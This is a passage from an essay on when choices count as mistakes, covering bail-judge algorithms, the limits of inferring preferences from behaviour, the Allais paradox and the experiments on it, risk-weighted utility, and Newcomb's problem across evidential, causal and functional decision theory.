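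Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing the judges who had failed the test with an algorithm. Using the algorithm only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk did at least as well as the judges under every weighting of missed court dates against detention that he considered, and under some weightings it raised his worst-case measure of social welfare by up to 20%. Replacing those judges completely could reduce the same measure by up to 25%, depending on the weighting. So a judge can make systematic mistakes and still make some decisions better than the algorithm, perhaps because she has information that it doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops similar methods to test whether people who override an algorithm add useful information or bring back their own mistakes.

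According to *Deterrence Effects*, a study of supervised release in New York City, a 2020 reform made most defendants ineligible for money bail and detention, so judges must release them, with or without supervision. Releasing a risky defendant isn't a mistake when the judge has no power to detain him, so results from 2008 to 2013 don't show how many judges err today.

### Behaviour without assumptions about aims

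Rambachan's method assumes a good deal about judges from the start, including that they dislike both missed court dates and needless detention. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about an agent's aims without any such assumptions. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a computer to try to infer what people want from what they do.

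They describe an agent by two things. A *reward function*, *R*, specifies how good each action is for the agent in each situation. A *planner*, *p*, turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. If π is the agent's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every situation, then

*p*(*R*) = π

An observer who knows the agent's policy π perfectly still cannot work out its planner *p* and reward function *R* from π alone. For any *R*, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. This pair fits the behaviour exactly, so the behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because π already includes everything it would ever do. By the complete class theorem, any decision rule that no other rule dominates is optimal under some prior, but here even the worst behaviour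 fits every possible aim, because the planner can be as incompetent as we like.

The obvious reply is that such a planner is contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They found that absurd explanations are among the simplest. For a bail judge, three of them would be:

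- She wants nothing, and simply makes the decisions she makes.
- She wants to make exactly these decisions, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid making exactly these decisions, and always fails.

Any explanation of the judge's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. A program that reproduces it needs only a few more lines to become any of these three explanations, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation possible. A believable explanation would have to add details, such as how much the judge underestimates the risk of defendants who have missed court before, and whether she does so more when she is tired.

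We also can't tell a believable explanation from its opposite by choosing the simpler one. If a judge wants defendants to return to court and is fairly good at choosing whom to release, her behaviour also fits a judge who wants them to flee and is equally bad at achieving that. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner.

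The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose the believable explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the believable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that human biases involve a lot of detail and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them. But the problem of the opposite explanation remains even if the conjecture is false.

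### Assumptions that restore an answer

To get an answer, the observer has to add assumptions about which aims are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of them.

A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a judge releases a certain kind of defendant 73% of the time, the observer infers that she values release about one unit more than detention, because e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. This works when her mistakes are random. But if she consistently overestimates the risk of young men, the observer will mistake that error for a preference for detaining them.

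Other researchers specify particular biases, such as short-sightedness or a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, and estimate their strength together with the person's aims. An observer could also assume that people make the best use of limited mental resources, as in the resource-rational account of anchoring. Armstrong and Mindermann think that this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

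Rambachan's assumptions are less demanding. They exclude a judge who wants defendants to flee, and one who wants to make exactly the decisions she makes for their own sake. Rambachan does not have to identify the judge's actual aims, because his test only checks whether any of the aims he allows fit her decisions. He can therefore find mistakes without contradicting the theorem. Someone who rejects his restrictions on a judge's aims can still reject his conclusion that the judge made mistakes.

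Observers can also look at how an agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing as confidently as if he had that pair. Alice stays in instead of folding. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. Her decision is the same in both cases, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards and stayed in because they were good, or from Bob's behaviour and stayed in because her chances were bad.

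Even then, we would have to assume that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Relying on a judge's written reasons raises a similar problem, because we would have to assume that they describe how she actually decided.

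## The Allais gambles: when people break an axiom of rational choice

Rambachan looks for pairs of bail decisions that no permitted set of aims could make optimal. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais tested expected utility theory in a similar way, using two choices between gambles. Many people make a pair of choices that no set of values can make optimal under the theory. Rambachan concludes from such a pair that the judge made a mistake, but Allais concluded that the theory was the wrong standard.

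### Two pairs of gambles

The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory the gambles challenged, described them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

A person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then separately between Gambles 3 and 4. Many people take Gamble 1 because they don't want to risk a certain half a million dollars. They then take Gamble 4 because a 10% chance of the larger prize looks much better than an 11% chance of the smaller one. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller prizes in 1979, 82% of people took the certain amount in the first choice, and 83% chose the slightly smaller chance of the larger prize in the second.

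To see why these choices don't fit expected utility, write u(0), u(5) and u(25) for the utility of winning nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000.

1. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that u(5) > 0.10 u(25) + 0.89 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89 u(5) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(5) > 0.10 u(25) + 0.01 u(0).
3. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.10 u(25) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(5) + 0.89 u(0).
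4. Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(25) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(5).

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The contradiction remains even if the person is cautious because extra money matters less to the rich, since that only changes the value of u(25).

By this criterion, one of the two choices must be suboptimal, but we need the person's utilities to know which. Let u(0) be 0 and u(5) be 1. If u(25) is 1.2, Gamble 2 is worth 1.01 against 1 for Gamble 1, so the mistake was to take the certain half million. If u(25) is 1.05, Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 against 0.105 for Gamble 4, so the mistake was to take Gamble 4. In both examples the loss is at most a hundredth of what the half million is worth to that person.

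### Why the other 89 tickets should not matter

The axiom that these choices break is called *independence*. If a person prefers *p* to *q*, then for any third gamble *r* and any probability λ above zero, they should also prefer

λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* to λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here *p* is $500,000 for certain, *q* is a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and λ is 11%. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of *p* and an 89% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 2 replaces *p* with *q*. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2, except that the 89% chance is of nothing. Someone who prefers *p* to *q* should take Gambles 1 and 3, and someone who prefers *q* should take Gambles 2 and 4.

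The main argument for independence is that only one ticket can win. Two goods received together can affect each other's worth, as a left shoe and a right shoe do. But nobody receives both the prize on ticket 5 and the prize on ticket 50, so it is hard to see how one could affect the worth of the other. In each choice, the two gambles give the same prize if a ticket from 12 to 100 wins, so the decision matters only if a ticket from 1 to 11 wins, and for those tickets the two choices offer the same prizes.

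This argument persuaded Savage to change one of his own choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that Allais put the gambles to him during a lunch break at a Paris conference where Savage was presenting his theory. Savage chose 1 and 4, which broke one of his own axioms. He later looked at the choices ticket by ticket and decided that he would rather have $500,000 outright than a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

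Savage couldn't tell from the contradiction alone which choice to change, since switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would also have removed it. He found out only by thinking about what he wanted. Dietrich and colleagues think this matters for economists who want governments to steer people away from choices that those people would themselves call errors. Such economists have to know which preference came from faulty thinking, and they can't learn that just from seeing that an axiom was broken.

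Other theorists have questioned whether independence is the assumption to blame. The philosopher Isaac Levi dropped the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that Levi's theory allows a person to make both usual choices without violating independence. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the debate could instead be about whether preferences must be transitive, or whether only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter.

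The usual choices also become consistent if we count regret as part of the outcome. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain half million dollars, and may feel much worse than someone who wins nothing in Gamble 4. Winning nothing is then a different outcome in each gamble. But with u(25) at 1.2, the regret must be worse than missing out on half a million dollars. We would also need separate evidence of it, as with the burden of thinking in the anchoring studies, because if we could assume regret whenever a choice seemed inconsistent, no choice could ever break the axiom.

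### People who read the opposing argument

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant his gambles as an argument about "the rational man", not as a report of what real people do. On this reading, Allais cared less about whether a set of choices was rational than about whether the person making them was. If sensible people still choose 1 and 4 after careful thought, that counts against the axiom.

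In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make Allais's choices. People who broke the axiom then read an argument for Savage's position, and people who followed it read an argument for Allais's. When they chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response.

The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary. In a later repetition with 147 people and real payments, 60 broke the axiom at first and 61 did so after reading the opposing argument. The total barely changed because 32 of the first 60 began to obey the axiom after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the other 87 began to break it after reading Allais's. At first the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

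Changing one's choice after hearing an argument is therefore weak evidence that the first choice was a mistake. If it were enough to prove a mistake, the same experiment would show that both breaking the axiom and following it are mistakes.

### Choosing the axiom before the gambles

The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which principles they accepted before confronting them with their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding what the axiom and the choices imply. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 for an hour, including $7 for turning up. It had three stages:

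1. Participants considered 18 rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six rules were axioms, six were the opposites of those axioms, and six were meaningless.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked to produce as many violations as possible.
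3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw the two side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Decisions from every stage could determine a participant's payment. If the payment depended on a rule the participant had selected, the researchers applied that rule to a new set of lotteries and paid out the lottery it picked. Selecting a rule just to please the researchers could therefore cost the participant money.

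| Axiom | Selected it | Broke it, among those who selected it | Changed their choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

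The last three columns show shares of violations, not of people, and leave out a few cases in which participants made some other change. Dominance means choosing the lottery that offers a better chance of beating any given amount. Consistency means making the same choice each time. Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, removing an option that a person didn't choose should not change their choice.

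Across all six axioms, participants changed their choices in 47% of the 468 violations, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants broke axioms they had selected 30% of the time and axioms they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Branch independence, which follows from independence, is the axiom that most closely matches Allais's gambles. It requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when the part they share is replaced, as when tickets 12–100 pay nothing instead of $500,000. Nobody who broke this axiom responded by simply dropping it, but only one question tested it, and there were only 22 violations.

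### What a revised choice shows

When someone selects an axiom to follow, makes a choice that breaks it and then revises the choice to fit, we can reasonably call the first choice a mistake by that person's own standard. But participants could also have revised their choices because they trusted the researchers to know the right answer.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites of the axioms as a check. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Participants selected the opposites only about 11% of the time, so they were not accepting every rule they saw. According to the appendix, 39% of participants selected all six axioms and none of the opposites. When participants resolved a conflict between a rule and their own choices, they favored the rule 79% of the time if it was an axiom, but only 36% if it was an opposite.

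The evidence for independence itself is weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people, a tenth of whom could win a bonus that depended on their decisions. Three-quarters selected independence, and a quarter selected its opposite. When people who had selected independence made choices that conflicted with it, they changed the choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%, so participants were just as willing to change their choices to fit a senseless rule as to fit the axiom. People who selected the senseless rule may have been confused or inattentive, so the comparison is imperfect. But it means that a revision towards independence could reflect confusion or deference instead of conviction.

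We should be just as careful about the conflicts that people left unresolved, because a low rate of revision doesn't show that an axiom is a bad standard. People may have been tired. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants faced more conflicts, and left 33% of the first ones unresolved but 65% of the last. They may also have failed to understand the conflict. People changed their choices to satisfy dominance even less often than to satisfy independence, although almost nobody defends taking a lottery that is worse in every respect.

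In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck interpreted most of the violations in their sample as mistakes. In the published article, they say only that violations can be mistakes, which fits the evidence better.

### Giving risk a weight of its own

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a person can choose 1 and 4 without making a mistake. In standard theory, caution about money has to come from the utilities, for example because a second million adds less to a person's life than the first. Buchak thinks people may also reasonably differ in how much weight they give to a chance of doing better compared with the risk of doing badly.

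Her formula starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble with three outcomes, its value is

u(worst) + r(P of at least the middle) · [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(P of the best) · [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(*p*) = *p*², so that a 10% chance of an improvement counts as only 1%. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the gambles are worth:

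- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200

This person takes Gambles 1 and 4, and both choices are optimal by Buchak's criterion. Buchak accepts that nobody receives the prizes on two tickets together. But a person has to choose a whole gamble, and may care about how good its worst outcome is and how likely they are to do better. Those features depend on all the tickets. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 introduces a chance of winning nothing, whereas in the second pair that chance is already large.

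Critics reply that people who choose this way can have reason to avoid free information. Suppose Rosa weighs risk by this formula and is offered the first pair of gambles. She takes Gamble 1 if she must choose now, but she can also wait and first learn whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it isn't, both gambles give her $500,000. If it is, she will choose Gamble 2, because she values its chance at the larger prize at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the certain $500,000 at 1. Waiting therefore amounts to taking Gamble 2, which she now ranks lower, so she would pay a little to choose before learning about the ticket. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximise expected utility never expect to do worse by waiting for free information before they choose.

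Rosa could avoid the problem by planning to take the half million and keeping to her plan. But when the time came, she would have to turn down an option she then ranked higher. Or she could accept that her ranking will change and pay to choose early, as people do when they lock away money they might otherwise spend. Defenders of Buchak's theory can accept these drawbacks as a consequence of caring about risk. Defenders of independence think a rational person would not face them.

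Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg also object, in *Risk Writ Large* (2017), that winning $500,000 is not a final outcome, because the winner's later life could go well or badly. If we apply Buchak's formula to whole lives instead of sums of money, even Gamble 1 is risky. They show that under one natural set of assumptions about those risks, the version of the formula in her book no longer favours the choices people usually make. That version may therefore explain those choices only when we treat the prizes as more certain than they are.

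### From what people accept to what they ought to do

In 1999, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed using the behaviour of reflective people to help settle such disputes. They treat it as some evidence that a principle is the right one to apply if people who understand the problem better, or think harder about it, are more likely to follow the principle. They found that students with higher scores on ability tests gave the standard answer more often on many reasoning problems, though not all.

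The online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck allows a rough test of this idea for independence. Participants answered ten questions like the one about the bat and the ball, in which an answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. So the more reflective participants were no more likely to side with the axiom. However, people who understood the instructions better were more likely to select independence in the first place.

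Even a clear result would not by itself tell us what people ought to do. Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans made this objection in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011). They argued that when several standards compete, psychologists often infer the correct one from what people do, or from what the cleverest people do. But the claim that reflective people follow independence only describes how people behave. The conclusion that everyone should follow it requires a further premise, such as that people ought to choose as they would after reflection, and no experiment can establish that premise. Elqayam and Evans advised psychologists to use formal theories to describe thinking and to stop using them to evaluate it.

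Stanovich replied that they had wrongly separated the axioms from the practical aim of getting what one wants. Decision theorists value the axioms because following them is supposed to help people achieve their goals. This justification doesn't depend on how many people accept the axioms, but it doesn't settle Allais's case, because Buchak also claims that her rule tells people how to pursue their goals. She disagrees with Savage about whether doing so means getting the highest average. Other critics pointed out that nobody can teach better reasoning without some view of what better reasoning is. That is a good reason to keep standards for evaluating decisions, but it doesn't show which standard is right.

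The economist Itzhak Gilboa supplies the missing premise with a definition. Dietrich and colleagues report that he calls behaviour rational for a particular person if that person does not wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. By this test, choosing 1 and 4 was irrational for Savage, who changed his mind, but would be rational for somebody who understood his argument and still did not wish to change. Experiments can show whether a person's behaviour passes this test. The drawback is that the same choices for the same prizes can be rational for one person and irrational for another.

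### Measuring conformity to a disputed standard

A researcher can measure how closely someone follows a standard without claiming that the standard is correct. Helzner does this for expected utility, which he treats as a coherence standard for cases where nobody has a list of the right decisions. He argues that *if* expected utility is the standard, a graded measure of conformity is more useful than a verdict of "rational" or "irrational", because real decision makers only ever follow the standard approximately.

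Helzner treats agents as noisily rational, as some researchers do when they infer people's aims, but multiplies each option's expected utility by a number α. The chance of choosing *c* is then proportional to e^(α · EU(*c*)), where EU is expected utility by the agent's own beliefs and values, and α is the measure of conformity. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and as α grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the best option. If one of two options has an expected utility 0.1 higher than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time when α is 10 and 99% when α is 50.

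In simulations, Helzner could estimate α fairly precisely from a realistic number of choices. But he could barely determine the agent's beliefs and values, because different combinations of them fit the same choices. Adding gambles with known probabilities should in principle have revealed the values, but it hardly helped with realistic amounts of data.

Helzner also tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns. He varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He found a systematic effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task, and claimed none in the other two. He presents these results as a demonstration of the method and doesn't rank the models by rationality.

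Allais's gambles show that such a score may not measure how well an agent reasons. Suppose Rosa always chooses 1 and 4, and we fit α to those choices alone. Under expected utility, the difference between Gambles 1 and 2 equals the difference between Gambles 3 and 4, so one of her choices counts for the theory as strongly as the other counts against it. The best-fitting α is therefore 0, the same as for someone who tosses a coin, unless her utilities make the gambles in each pair exactly equal. Yet Rosa is perfectly predictable and may be following Buchak's rule without error. Her score of 0 is correct as a measure of how well her choices track expected utility, but we can call those choices mistakes only if she should have followed expected utility.

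## Newcomb's problem: when the theory of rational choice is itself disputed

Savage and Buchak disagree about whether people should maximise expected utility. Even people who think we should can disagree about how to calculate expected utility, as a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb shows. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969.

Leila stands in front of two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor, who is right about such choices 99% of the time, predicted what Leila would do. If he expected her to take only the closed box, he put the million in it. Otherwise he left it empty. Leila knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box. Suppose that every dollar is worth the same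 to her.

### Two ways to calculate expected utility

Under evidential decision theory, Leila weights each outcome by its probability given her choice. If she takes one box, the predictor probably foresaw it and the million is probably there. If she takes both, the closed box is probably empty.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

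Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice can cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so for both options she uses the same probability *p* that it is there.

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the causal theory ranks one-boxing $1,000 below two-boxing. The evidential theory instead ranks two-boxing $979,000 below one-boxing.

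Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives general formulas for both theories. Let *K* be a circumstance that the agent's choice can't affect, such as the million being in the box, and let u be the utility of the result. The value of an option *A* is

- evidential: Σ P(*K* | *A*) · u(*A*, *K*)
- causal: Σ P(*K*) · u(*A*, *K*)

with the sum taken over all the possible circumstances. The formulas give the same answer unless the choice is evidence about something it can't affect.

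The dispute also makes it harder to say which options are dominated, because we can describe Leila's states in two ways:

| Choice | Million in the box | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Two-boxing dominates if the states are the possible contents of the box, but neither option dominates if the states are whether the prediction was right. Causal theorists accept only the first description, because Leila's choice can affect whether yesterday's prediction turns out right, but not what is in the box.

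Under the evidential theory, one-boxing is better whenever the probability of getting the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher if you one-box than if you two-box. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is therefore accurate enough.

Another imaginary case makes the evidential theory look worse. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives most of them a fatal cancer. Somebody who would enjoy smoking can't change whether she has the lesion by abstaining. Yet choosing to smoke is evidence that she has it, so evidential theorists seem committed to telling her to abstain. Some of them reply that she can already tell from her craving whether she is likely to have the lesion, so her choice is no further evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that versions of the theory that use this defence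 also recommend taking both boxes.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

If many people face Newcomb's problem, those who take one box will leave with $990,000 on average and those who take both with $11,000. One-boxers argue that a theory that predictably makes its followers poorer can't be the right theory of rational choice.

The philosopher David Lewis replied for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the closed box was already empty when they chose, and taking it alone would have left them with nothing. They are poorer, he argued, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

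Wells illustrates the reply with an observer who fills the closed box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers will be much richer. But the one-boxers still leave $1,000 behind for no reason, since leaving it doesn't change their eye colour. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causal theorists choose from an excellent menu and evidential theorists choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take that as evidence for their theory.

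One-boxers can answer that choosing one box should make Leila more confident that the million is there, but shouldn't change her belief about her eye colour, which she already knows. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the contents of the box fixed, two-boxers always do better by $1,000. If we hold only the predictor's method fixed, one-boxers do better by $979,000 on average. Causal theorists hold the contents fixed because Leila can't affect them, but their opponents reject the principle that we should hold fixed whatever she can't affect.

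Lewis himself called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to show that a predictor could make the followers of any theory poor, so that being poor wouldn't count against any of them, but he found that this didn't work for the evidential theory. Suppose the predictor announces that he will give a million to people who make whichever choice the evidential theory rules out. If Leila believes him, making that choice is good evidence that she will get a million, so the theory recommends it and the predictor can't keep his promise.

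Two other philosophers have tried to settle the dispute, one from each side. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks Lewis's claim that the two-boxers lacked the opportunity to be rich. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something for his own reasons, unaware that a device would have made him do it if he hadn't chosen to. Many philosophers say that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't use Lewis's defence. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, defends the causal side by tying rational choice to the wealth people create instead of the wealth they have, which keeps a connection between rationality and success. But if the wealth an agent creates is the difference her act makes to her wealth, evidential theorists have no more reason to accept this measure than to accept the causal theory itself.

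### Games in which one-boxers lose

If making the agent rich were a good test of a decision theory, the evidential theory would have to pass it in other games too. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) describes a game in which it seems to fail. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must bet either on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

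Under the evidential theory, she should bet on the Red Sox if she hears that she will win, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. She should also bet on them if she hears that she will lose, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. On average, always betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents a game, while a causal theorist who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

Wells explains why this argument fails. Among people who have heard the same news, those who bet on the Red Sox do better than those who bet on the Yankees, earning more if they were told they would win and losing less if they were told they would lose. They do worse overall only because they hear bad news more often. Arntzenius also acknowledged in a note that the causal theory recommends the Yankees every time only if the agent has no opinion about which bet she will place. If she hears that she will lose and expects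 to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win.

Wells therefore designed a game in which a coin decides everyone's opportunities. If the coin lands heads, a box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it lands tails, the box contains a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying seems pointless. A predictor has predicted whether she will pay, and he controls a light. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he predicted that she would take the box free. He turns it off if the box contains the bill and he predicted that she would pay. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

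With a perfect predictor, the evidential values after looking are:

| Light | Take the box free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| On | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, for example, the predictor must have foreseen that she would pay, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque. She is then certain to gain $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. An evidential theorist would pay for the box whether the light was on or off, and would lose $2,000 on average. Because she can foresee this, she pays $2,000 not to look at the light and then takes the box free, which still loses her $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same chance of getting the cheque, so Wells concludes that the evidential theorist is poorer because of her decisions.

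Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which this is true. He thinks Wells's example could describe four different problems, and that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. He also offers a game in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidential theorists but end up poorer. Part of his objection, as Weatherson (2024) describes it in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is that when the two players decide whether to look at the light, each knows which theory she will follow afterwards, so they have different evidence about what will happen.

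Weatherson points out that the same is true of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their riches either. This seems right, so evidential theorists can't easily dismiss Wells's game without giving up the argument from riches.

Weatherson also describes a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. The player sees a coin land and says "up" or "down", and a demon who hasn't seen the coin guesses how it landed. The demon has also predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would say after heads and after tails. After heads, "up" is worth 400 points if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if he guesses right, while "down" is worth nothing, so everyone says "up". The theories disagree only after tails, when the player can expect the following:

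| The player says | Demon predicted "up" after tails | Demon predicted "down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the demon is almost always right, the evidential theory compares 34 with 44 and recommends "down". Causal theorists disagree among themselves about choices like this one, but one group adds up each row and recommends "up", by 74 to 66. Somebody who always says "up" averages 127 points, because the demon has to guess how the coin landed. Saying "down" after tails reveals the result and lowers the average to 42.

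If the prize of 400 were only 50, the player who always says "up" would average 39.5, and the evidential theorist would be richer. Yet the advice of each theory would stay the same, because the prize is available only after heads, when the two theories agree. Weatherson concludes that a defender of the evidential theory can't coherently use the argument from riches. He doesn't claim that the game refutes the evidential theory or supports its rival, whose followers still earn less in Newcomb's problem.

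We can compare theories by the average earnings of agents who follow them, once we have chosen the games and decided what to hold fixed. But each theory's supporters can find games in which agents who follow it earn more, and their disagreement about what to hold fixed is much the same as their disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Average earnings alone therefore can't settle which theory is correct.

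### Judging the disposition instead of the act

Weatherson leaves open whether the argument from riches could support a theory that does not judge each act by its consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a theory, called *functional decision theory*. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would give the best result everywhere that procedure runs.

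"Functional Decision Theory" introduces its theory with a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way, in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both betray, each gets $1,000. If only one betrays, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist betrays, because she can't affect what her twin does and betraying earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin chooses. Her twin reasons the same way and also betrays, so each leaves with $1,000. A functional theorist cooperates, because she reasons that her twin's procedure will reach the same conclusion as hers.

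Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has something like a twin of Leila in his head, because he predicts her choice from a model of how she decides. His prediction matches her choice just as two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Leila should therefore take one box. The lesion contains no such model, so a functional theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke.

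Functional decision theory does better than causal and evidential decision theory in a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. Once she is in town, paying can't help her, so causal and evidential theorists would keep their money. A driver who predicts well would therefore leave them in the desert and rescue a functional theorist, who would pay.

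Critics reply that irrationality can be beneficial. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is sufficiently rational. People facing this demon would benefit from being less rational, but that benefit wouldn't make their reasoning any better. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for how they decide. They argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

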